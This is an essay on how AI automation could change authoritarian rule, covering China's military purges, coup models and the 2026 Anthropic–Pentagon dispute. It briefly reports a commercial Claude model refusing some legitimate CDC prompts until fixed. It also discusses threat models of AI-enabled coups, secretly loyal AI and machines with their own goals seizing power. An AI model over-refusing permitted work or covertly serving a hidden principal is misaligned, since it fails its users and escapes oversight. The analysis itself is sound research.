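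Censors have also automated much of their work. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, intended for a language model that would flag politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. A language model can often recognize the subject of a complaint that contains no banned word, which a keyword filter would miss. It isn't known who built the dataset or whether anyone used the model. Officials still have to decide what counts as sensitive, and that changes with events such as a minister's dismissal or a factory fire.

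The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance depends more on the Communist Party's organization than on technology. He estimates from local records that roughly one person in a hundred is an informant. The protests against pandemic lockdowns in November 2022 partly support his argument. Cameras did not prevent crowds from gathering in several large cities, but police later used phone data to trace participants, then called them or went to their homes.

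### Studies of surveillance and unrest

There is decent evidence that these tools reduce protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts with more than 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, which makes its effect hard to measure, because the places with the most cameras are also the places that had trouble. The paper therefore looked at weather conditions that make protests more likely. Those conditions led to fewer protests where the police had already bought more facial recognition than where they had bought less.

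The measure of unrest came from a database of news reports, so it would miss protests that censors kept out of the news. A police force that buys cameras may also be improving in other ways that reduce unrest. The weather comparison helps with the first problem only if censorship didn't vary with the weather, which seems a fair assumption, but it helps less with the second.

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compares Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance with counties that had not yet adopted it. Adoption led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents no longer has to buy off everyone. Spending on public security also rose, which suggests that surveillance gave the police more to do. If software were replacing officers, that spending should eventually fall.

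*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, covers 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, 37 of which collapsed. Those that survived had used more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. This is weaker evidence, since a rich and well-organized state is more likely both to survive and to be able to afford the technology.

All three studies use data from 2020 or earlier, before governments had capable language models. Sania and colleagues studied more recent deployments but did not estimate their effect on unrest. These studies also cover only digital repression directed at citizens, which in Svolik's terms addresses the problem of authoritarian control. None of them tested whether it makes generals or ministers less likely to turn on the ruler.

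### The removals, 2023 to 2026

The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces on behalf of the party. It had seven members in 2022, including Xi, its chairman, and five of them have since been purged. Most of the dates below come from The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), which compiles other outlets' reports.

| Member | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
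| Li Shangfu | Defense minister from 2023 | Last seen in August 2023, expelled from the party in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work, including senior appointments | Suspended in November 2024, expelled in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
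| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline until July 2026, vice chairman from October 2025 | In office, joined the Politburo in October 2026 |
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |

Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising. He had known Xi since childhood, and their fathers had fought together in the 1940s, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. In 2022 Xi kept him in the Politburo, the party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, although he was 72. The same report says that in May 2026 Li Shangfu and his predecessor as defense minister, Wei Fenghe, received death sentences with a two-year reprieve.

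The purge reached well below the commission. By February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organization, had counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022. UA.News' *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report, counts about 30 generals investigated since 2023 and nine more who have disappeared from public view. The two counts probably cover different ranks and define removal differently.

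In late October 2026 the party's Central Committee met and confirmed 33 expulsions. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 279 full and alternate members attended, out of 376 elected in 2022. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) notes that the difference between these figures does not equal the number purged. The removals continued in November, when four major generals gave up their seats in the national legislature, prompting speculation that they too were under investigation (Okezone's *China Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye Antikorupsi*, 2026).

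Xi has been slow to fill the vacancies. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August, but that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. The October meeting left the commission with two members.

### Explanations for the purge

According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators concluded that the two men had formed "self-serving cliques," been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taken enormous bribes for helping other officers win promotion. The army's newspaper had earlier accused them of damaging Xi's authority and harming combat effectiveness. The official findings do not allege a coup plot, and there is no report of any unit acting on Zhang Youxia's behalf.

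Corruption is a plausible explanation for the purge, though it explains the timing poorly. Boursorama's *Zhang Shengmin, le Monsieur propre de l'armée chinoise promu au Politburo*, an AFP report, describes recurring scandals over promotions, equipment contracts and budgets. Eight of the 18 civilians disciplined at the October meeting came from state-owned arms makers, according to HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, a summary by a news aggregator. A purely political purge would seem to have little reason to include so many of them. However, Zhang Youxia had run the army's equipment department before Li Shangfu did, so investigators had reason to look at him from 2023, yet they announced nothing for more than two years.

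Another possible explanation is a fight between factions, but it is hard to identify a winner. The expelled officers include Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi since Xi was a provincial party chief in the 2000s, and Fang Yongxiang, from a network of officers connected with Fujian province. HeadTopics places Zhang Youxia in a different network from the northwest that was also friendly to Xi. Rivals in these networks may have informed on one another, but there is no public evidence of that.

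Doubts about loyalty explain more of the purge, including the charge of selling promotions. Officers who buy their rank from a general owe him their careers, and they know who else does. If he broke with Xi, each could guess that the others would follow, and Przeworski's model suggests that a split is dangerous because of such expectations. Xi could therefore have seen a corrupt general as a threat even if the general had no plan to move against him. According to HeadTopics, Xi warned a gathering of officers that the army must contain no one with a divided heart toward the party.

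Readiness for war is probably part of the explanation too. Xi wants a more capable army by its centenary in August 2027, and in a January speech he complained that some orders "are not applied or are applied incorrectly" (ABC Color). If that was his main purpose, however, the purges had a serious drawback, because they left nobody on the commission with a background in operations. The only other remaining member, Zhang Shengmin, spent most of his career in political work. Steve Tsang of the University of London told AFP that Zhang Shengmin stood out more for his loyalty to Xi than for his military professionalism. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the purges strengthen Xi's control but raise doubts about whether the army could fight, especially over Taiwan.

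This evidence suggests that concern about loyalty best explains who was purged and who survived, though many of the cases also had a real basis in corruption. The judgment is tentative because nearly all the evidence comes from the party that carried out the purge.

### When rulers purge

In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) argues that rulers purge their generals when they least fear a coup, because a general who feels threatened may strike first. In 1999 Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief and took over the government within 17 hours. Japarov also dismissed Tashiyev while he was out of the country, but no coup followed. The important difference was that Musharraf had armed supporters willing to act for him in his absence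 and Tashiyev did not.

Sudduth's model has two periods. In the first, the ruler chooses the size of the purge, c, and the officers then decide whether to stage a coup. A coup in the first period would succeed with probability p₁, and one in the second with probability p₂/(1 + c), where p₂ is the second-period probability without a purge. The officers tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off, so the largest purge the ruler can carry out without provoking a coup is c = p₂/p₁ − 1.

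Suppose a coup has a 20 percent chance of success this year and would have a 30 percent chance next year. The ruler can purge until next year's chance falls to 20 percent. If he goes further, the officers do better by attempting the coup this year. If the chances are instead 30 percent this year and 20 percent next year, the officers already have reason to act now, and a purge gains him nothing. A ruler therefore purges when his officers are temporarily weak and expect to recover, provided that the purge itself doesn't harm him too much.

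To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Purges occurred in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data. A ruler who has just taken power in a coup should be unusually safe, because everyone has seen that enough armed men support him. Such rulers did face a lower risk of being overthrown for about their first three years, and they were more likely than other dictators to carry out purges for about their first six. More generally, rulers purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when the estimated risk of a successful coup was low by their country's standards.

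Sudduth had to estimate that risk statistically, since nobody can observe it, and judge from news accounts whether a dismissal was political. Londregan and Poole had earlier found that a successful coup makes another more likely for up to six years, which suggests that new rulers may be less safe than they look.

The theory fits what is known about China. Xi did not come to power in a coup, and Sudduth found that such rulers are least likely to purge when they first take office. In 2014 and 2015 his investigators pursued, among others, two retired vice chairmen of the military commission. He then reorganized the army, and in August 2017 investigators moved against two serving members of the commission, Fang Fenghui and Zhang Yang. He removed most of the commission, a few members at a time, only after winning a third term in 2022. But almost any gradual purge would fit the theory. Inferring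 from the purge that the generals were weak, and then explaining the purge by their weakness, would be circular.

### Whom they purge first

After a coup, the new ruler is surrounded by people who have just shown that they are willing to overthrow a ruler. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) studies 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power between 1948 and 2000 in coups that replaced the whole ruling group. It argues that the ruler weighs how useful a colleague is against how dangerous he has proved to be. Officers and security chiefs are useful because they protect the government from outsiders, and rulers purged them less often than they purged civilians. But officers who had played a leading part in the coup were significantly more likely to be purged than other officers.

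Iraq after the coup of July 1968 is an example. Brigadier Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president, and the two generals who had led the plot with him became ministers of defense and the interior. In 1970 Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, persuaded al-Bakr that the defense minister was planning a coup. Al-Bakr removed him, and an assassin killed him in Kuwait the following year. Al-Bakr later sent the other general abroad as an ambassador. Saddam had built up the party's security service and decided much of what al-Bakr heard about his colleagues. In 1979 he forced al-Bakr out and took the presidency.

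Xi had no fellow plotters to remove, so these results apply to him only loosely. But they show that a ruler may purge a colleague for what he could do, even without evidence that he is planning it.

### Who watches the generals

Better monitoring could plausibly make insiders less dangerous. Officers have to contact one another to plan a coup, and meeting, calling or moving money now leaves more traces than it used to. In the Philippines, an ordinary informer was enough to wreck the plot against Marcos. No comparable evidence exists for China. Xinhua credits the military commission's own disciplinary inspectors with the case against Zhang Youxia. They very likely examined his phone and bank records, but there is no public account of what they learned from digital surveillance.

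Whether monitoring makes purges easier is less clear. In Sudduth's model, the largest purge officers would tolerate depends on the ratio between a coup's chance of success now and its chance in later years. If monitoring permanently halved both, that limit would stay the same, and the ruler would gain less by purging because he would have less to fear. Monitoring gives him a better opportunity to purge when it catches officers off guard and they expect to learn how to evade it. If they expect it to keep improving, they have a reason to attempt a coup before it does. The same problem arises when a ruler plans to replace officers with machines.

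The more lasting difficulty is that Xi has to rely on whoever runs the monitoring. Zhang Shengmin headed military discipline from 2017 to July 2026, and under him an unprecedented number of senior officers lost their posts. He is now the only soldier left on the commission and in the Politburo, and the first person promoted to the Politburo between party congresses since 1994, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, summarizing a Japan Times report, says he may also help choose and vet the new commanders. If so, he would influence both what Xi has been told about the old generals and who replaces them. There is no sign that he has misled Xi, but Xi would find it hard to check. In Sudan, Bashir relied on a spy chief who assured him that the protest camp was under control and helped overthrow him that same night.

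Chinese leaders know about this danger. Pei argues that the party deliberately divides surveillance among several agencies so that none becomes too powerful, which is counterbalancing applied to information. Xi has also been willing to purge security chiefs. Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw the police and the courts until 2012, received a life sentence in 2015. A ruler can replace a security chief, as Japarov replaced Tashiyev, but he still needs someone in the job. Dividing the work lets him compare reports, but it also gives each agency a reason to discredit its rivals and hide its own mistakes.

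AI could summarize those reports and look for contradictions between them, which would reduce the number of people Xi has to trust. He would still depend on the people who supply the data and maintain the system. For now he depends on officers. In July he appointed a new head of military discipline, Zhang Shuguang, but left him off the commission in October.

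## A state staffed by AI and the powers its insiders would lose

The Chinese state still needs officers to command its army and inspectors to watch those officers, despite its cameras and databases. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if a leader could give such work to AI systems that obeyed only him.

"AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, including weapons design, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. This AI would also control robots able to do a soldier's or a laborer's job. The paper acknowledges that these capabilities were far beyond those of AI at the time, and that people disagree about whether and when AI will reach them. AI has advanced a great deal since then,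 but armies and ministries still consist mostly of people.

A leader whose soldiers, civil servants and workers were all loyal AI systems would no longer need anyone's support. In one hypothetical scenario, a military threatened by a rival power hurries to buy AI-controlled robots, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. After a coup, the head of state could replace even the allies who had helped him.

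According to the paper, AI would probably not be this obedient by default, because courts, legislators and the press would push for systems that follow the law. But it warns that leaders already have the authority to demand loyal systems, and that a war or other emergency would weaken scrutiny.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss without any plotter, as states hand one task after another to AI because they compete with states that do the same. The paper identifies two ways human security forces can check a government. They can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it antagonizes them or badly harms the part of the population they come from. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Egypt's generals used the first check against Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and Colonel Balbas used the second when he held his fire outside Manila's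 Camp Crame.

Neither check is reliable. Syrian soldiers fired on protesters in 2011, and Iranian security forces killed thousands in January 2026. Automation would remove a protection that has often failed, but without that protection, several of the regimes that fell would probably have survived.

### Force

To replace soldiers and police, machines would have to guard buildings, search houses, make arrests, hold prisoners and disperse crowds. Most of the evidence on automation comes from war, where the main task is to destroy things.

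*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine learning is letting autonomous weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. *War by Other Means*, a magazine article in Palladium, reports that Russia and Ukraine have both fielded fully autonomous drones that have killed people, though most systems still need a constant link to an operator. Because jamming can cut a wireless link, both armies also fly drones on fiber-optic cables, which limit the drones' range. The article is weak evidence of how independent the autonomous drones were, since "fully autonomous" can mean choosing a target or just steering the last stretch toward one.

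The evidence is clearer for domestic repression, which still relies on people. People did the shooting in Iran in January 2026, and human guards held the palace in Niamey that August. Cost is one obstacle to replacing them with robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate from early 2025 that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, though mass production could bring that below $1.

However, a ruler may not need to replace everyone. Roff (2016), in *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, urged people debating such weapons to consider their use at home as well as abroad. A reader replied that less futuristic versions could shrink the loyal force a regime needs to survive.

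Replacing a single commander with an automated unit that never defects could stop most of a cascade of defections. In case 1 of the Philippine example, the ten commanders' thresholds ran from 0 to 9, and all ten defected. If the ruler replaces B, A still rebels, but C is waiting for two others, so the cascade stops at one defector. If the ruler replaces J instead, the other nine still defect. He cannot see the thresholds, so he does not know whom to replace, but replacing one commander at random would cut the number of defectors from ten to an average of 4.5.

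There is some historical evidence that weapons can substitute for loyal men. According to ScienceBlog, a statistical study by Asger Mose Wingender and Jacob Gerner Hariri of the University of Copenhagen links regimes' access to modern weapons with a lower chance of democratization. Wingender argues that a regime is stronger the more protesters it can kill with few resources. But a regime that expects to fight its own people has more reason to buy weapons, so the link may not be entirely causal.

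Replacing soldiers with automated force would mainly prevent a ruler from falling as Nicolae Ceaușescu did, when Romanian soldiers stopped firing on protesters. It would also remove people like the junior officers in Khartoum who protected protesters from riot police and made their generals fear a split in the army.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will see human operators as slower and perhaps more expensive than AI, and will think it irresponsible not to replace them. It also raises the question of whether military AI could allow the kind of disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded a submarine captain who wrongly thought war had begun not to launch a nuclear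 torpedo. An automated crew that obeyed the captain would have launched it.

### Administration

Officials can delay an order, leak it or go on strike. Thirty computer technicians walked out of the Philippine vote count in 1986, and unpaid civil servants in Benin joined the strikes that forced Mathieu Kérékou to call a national conference. To take away this leverage, AI would have to collect taxes, pay salaries, issue permits, prepare prosecutions and count votes, with few people left who could stop the process.

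Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labor, a leader could pursue every minor offense by his opponents while ignoring the same offenses by his friends. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies such as electoral commissions, which exist to check the executive and could not do so if their staff were loyal to it.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI was drafting contracts and analyzing legal documents by 2025, but AI-written legislation and judicial decisions were still future possibilities. The surveillance platform in Xinjiang is better evidence of what a repressive state has done. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the platform flagged people using simple rules, so even simple software can take over part of an official's judgment, though people still had to act on the platform's lists.

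AI could also change where a government gets its money. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated economy with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and other elites loyal. If AI produced most of a country's output, its government could likewise rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages. A ruler with oil still has to pay his guards, but a ruler who had both AI revenue and machine guards would need neither wage earners' taxes nor human guards. He would still depend on whoever owned the AI companies.

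Automated administration would weaken strikes and quiet refusals, but insiders might still be able to end a regime by legal means, as they did in Spain. AI could have drafted Adolfo Suárez's reform law, but the law needed the votes of two-thirds of the Cortes. To avoid such votes, a ruler would have to abolish or ignore the parliament, and he would still need people or machines to enforce that.

### Information

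The studies from China are decent evidence that AI helps a ruler control his citizens, but not that it helps him control his generals. Watching citizens could still protect him from his insiders, though. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on the government. In many of the African transitions that Bratton and van de Walle studied, the elite split after protests began, so a ruler who prevented the protests might never face the split.

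Watching the insiders themselves is harder. AI could detect signs of a plot, but a general who dislikes the president and still intends to obey him gives no such signs. In Przeworski's model, he may change his mind within hours because he expects others to defect. Colonel Balbas may not have known on the Sunday that he would refuse to fire on the Monday, in which case no surveillance system could have detected his decision in advance.

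### Organization and credibility

AI could take over some of a ruling party's campaigning. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson said recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. One tested AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum, and he recalled that they scored near the top of the range for human commenters. He expected skill at long-term political strategy to come later, because it is harder to train.

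Patronage poses a different problem because a party gives people jobs to secure support the ruler needs. Replacing those people with AI saves money but also removes their reason to support him. Sania and colleagues describe research on authoritarian institutions as tools for appeasing elites while repressing citizens. AI could run the party's membership lists, but it could not appease a regional boss who wanted to be a minister. The ruler could stop appeasing the boss only once he no longer needed the votes or men the boss controlled.

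Automation would not by itself stop insiders from joining the opposition. The ministers who left Kenya's ruling party in 2002 took their followers with them, and Péter Magyar was believable because he had belonged to Viktor Orbán's system. Better campaigning might have helped both governments, but to be safe from such defectors a ruler would have to stop holding elections he could lose, and then he would need force to deal with the reaction.

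AI is a poor substitute for the credibility that insiders give a regime. A respected general's support reassures other insiders because, unlike a machine, he has a career to lose. But an automated army might make his support less important. If everyone believed that the machines would never defect, few people would wait to see which side he took.

### What automation offers plotters

A plotter also needs people who will obey him and arrest the president, and other commanders have to stay out of the way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems internally, contrasts traditional coups, which require many human conspirators, with an AI-enabled coup that a small group could carry out. A smaller group is less likely to approach an informer like the one who exposed the Philippine plot of 1986.

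A general whose unit consists of machines does not have to wonder whether his captains will follow him, so he could defend the ruler more dependably or remove him more easily. If a ruler divided his automated forces among several generals so that none could overthrow him alone, he would be repeating Omar al-Bashir's arrangement in Sudan. Mutinies would become rarer, but a war between the generals could be worse because no soldiers could desert.

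A ruler who kept all the machines under his own command would face another danger, because forces that obey the president's office would obey whoever controlled it. In Iran, insiders governed for months in the name of a leader the public never saw. With an automated army, a similar group would have needed to convince fewer people that its orders were genuine.

Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a plotter might need the loyalty of only a small share of the machines, perhaps a tenth, if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He drew on Naunihal Singh's argument that a coup succeeds once the rest of the armed forces believe it already has. A new ruler also needs cooperation after taking power. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that was so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. A government that could replace uncooperative people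 with AI would feel much less of that pressure.

The advantage would therefore go to whoever gained control of the systems first. That would often be the ruler, since he can install them openly and claim that they should obey him. Davidson thinks autocracies such as Russia and China are especially exposed because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

### Striking before replacement

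The argument so far assumes that insiders let the ruler replace them. This example uses invented numbers and treats the leading insiders as one person deciding whether to stage a coup. A successful coup is worth 60, and a failed one is worth −40. Loyalty is worth 10 a year, and the insiders expect to keep their posts for five years. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of a coup is 60p − 40(1 − p), or 100p − 40.

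| Stage | Chance of success | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50% | 10 | 50 | Stay loyal |
| Insiders learn that AI will soon replace them | 50% | 10 | 5 | Strike |
| After automation | 10% | −30 | 5 at most | Stay loyal |

At first the insiders would need more than a 90 percent chance of success to risk a coup, but once they expect to lose their posts, 45 percent is enough. They are most dangerous at this stage because they still command their troops but have little to gain by staying loyal. After automation they may be even angrier, but a coup would probably fail, so they would attempt one only if obeying were even worse for them, for example because the ruler meant to imprison them.

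The mamluks who killed Turanshah in 1250 were in roughly this position, since he was giving the best posts to his own followers while the mamluks still had their weapons. Research on purges also fits this pattern, as does De Bruin's finding that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators split up their armed forces despite the significant risk of retaliation, and builds on research suggesting that timing is essential. None of this evidence concerns AI. A new militia usually takes over only part of the army's work, so officers facing full replacement by AI would have a stronger reason to act.

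The example leaves out coordination. Real insiders have to trust one another to act together. A ruler who replaces the palace guard this year and the tax service next year threatens only a few of them at a time, and the others may stay quiet and hope to keep their jobs. If he announced that AI would take over the whole army, every officer would know that the others faced the same loss. In Przeworski's model, a public signal like that can start a revolt.

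The argument also assumes that the insiders know what is coming. A ruler has good reason to present new systems as aids for overworked officers. If the chance of a successful coup has fallen below 45 percent by the time the officers understand the plan, the dangerous stage never arrives. But the ruler would struggle to keep the plan secret for long, because somebody has to buy, test and install the machines, and some of the people who know enough to do that would lose their posts.

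In a gradual rollout, the order of the steps matters more than the speed. Suppose automated surveillance and bodyguards cut a coup's chance of success to 35 percent while every general keeps his post. A coup is then worth −5 to the generals, so they would stay loyal even if they later learned that loyalty was worth nothing. They would be most dangerous if the ruler dismissed them before the new systems worked.

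The dictator could also try to compensate the insiders. In the second row, loyalty would have to be worth more than 10 instead of 5. A pension could in principle make up the difference, but the insiders would lose the power to enforce the promise just as the payments fell due. Boix and Svolik identify this problem in any bargain with a dictator. If he paid in advance, the insiders could take the money and stage the coup anyway. Paying each commander on the day he gave up his troops would avoid both problems, but the remaining commanders would see what was happening.

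### Reasons to doubt full replacement

Davidson himself has raised some of the best objections. He told AXRP that robot soldiers replacing human ones one-for-one were "just a simplification." A real automated military would have hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, all interacting in complicated ways. He raised this as an obstacle to a coup by an AI company, which he said might find it very hard to ensure that everything ultimately obeyed it. A head of state could command the machines openly, which would help, but he would also have to know that they would all obey him in a crisis that nobody could fully rehearse.

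A ruler might also distrust the AI. Davidson thinks a president who knew that a system had its own goals would be unwise to put it in charge of an army. But a ruler who wrongly believed his systems were loyal could use them to seize power and then lose it to them.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. It reasons that AI lacks the capacity for loyalty, sacrifice and honor that strong states rely on, and that a government cannot punish AI as it punishes people. The article also expects autonomous systems to develop in ways a regime cannot predict or control, while automation leaves more citizens redundant and disaffected.

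The point about loyalty is weaker than it looks, because many of Bashar al-Assad's officers fought for him out of fear of what would follow his defeat, and a ruler does not need honor in a machine that obeys him. The absence of punishment matters more if the machine disobeys, since the ruler cannot deter it with prison. He could retrain it or switch it off, but only if he noticed the problem in time and still had someone able to do it. The prediction about redundant citizens is also plausible, but they would endanger a ruler only if his automated police could not contain them.

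Full replacement also requires people to build, supply and repair the machines, and those people might refuse too. Palladium predicts that humans on the battlefield will move into maintenance, refinement and training, which would leave fewer of them but make some much harder to replace.

These objections are stronger against a state run entirely by AI than against one that uses enough AI to protect the ruler. A president with several thousand dependable machines around the capital would still need tax officials and mechanics, but they could not remove him overnight. Partial automation is therefore the more serious possibility in the near term, though it is also less stable because many insiders would still have the means to stop it.

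### Safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and divide control of it so that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens and that people should be able to shut the weapons down remotely. Because AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone other than their official commander, Forethought wants independent auditors to check for this.

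Some commercial AI already has rules of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

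Davidson and his co-authors designed their safeguards for democracies, where legislators, courts and rival companies can insist on them. In an autocracy, the safeguards would usually need approval from the ruler they are meant to restrain. Other countries could refuse to sell him powerful AI, but Davidson told AXRP that this might only cause a delay, because China could eventually develop its own and sell it to autocracies. He thought it more promising to encourage people who still have some power in such countries to see the danger early and outmaneuver the ruler. In the invented example, they would have to act while their chance of success was still above 45 percent.

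## Who could still refuse in an automated state, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that automates its army still needs suppliers, and they can set conditions. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for two purposes. President Donald Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The two sides were still in court in late November.

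### The two limits

Most of the facts are undisputed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes letters, emails and public statements from both sides. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

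Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The government held that the commander-in-chief, not a contractor, should decide how the military fights. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it, and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

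Anthropic's power to refuse was limited because its restrictions on the military's use of Claude were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from the claim that the company had such access.

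Anthropic could still decline to sign a contract or to supply the next model. It could also train a model to refuse certain tasks, although the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### The government's response and the two court cases

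On the afternoon of 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every military contractor from doing any business with it. Within hours OpenAI, a rival, announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

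Officials did not act as if Anthropic were dangerous. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

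Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged the other designation before a federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused in April to suspend it, describing the company's risk as mainly financial and the Pentagon's decision as wartime procurement, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of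 risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in military work, but other agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings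 that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What would change in an autocracy

Anthropic could refuse openly because it could take its complaint to the courts and the press. A judge restored its access to the rest of the government, and newspapers reported its side of the dispute. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies filed a brief in its support. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians backed its request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Anthropic also had income from private customers, although it told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

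Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude came to nothing, but a dictator could arrest its executives or seize the company, and no court would stop him. A company that expected this would probably not refuse.

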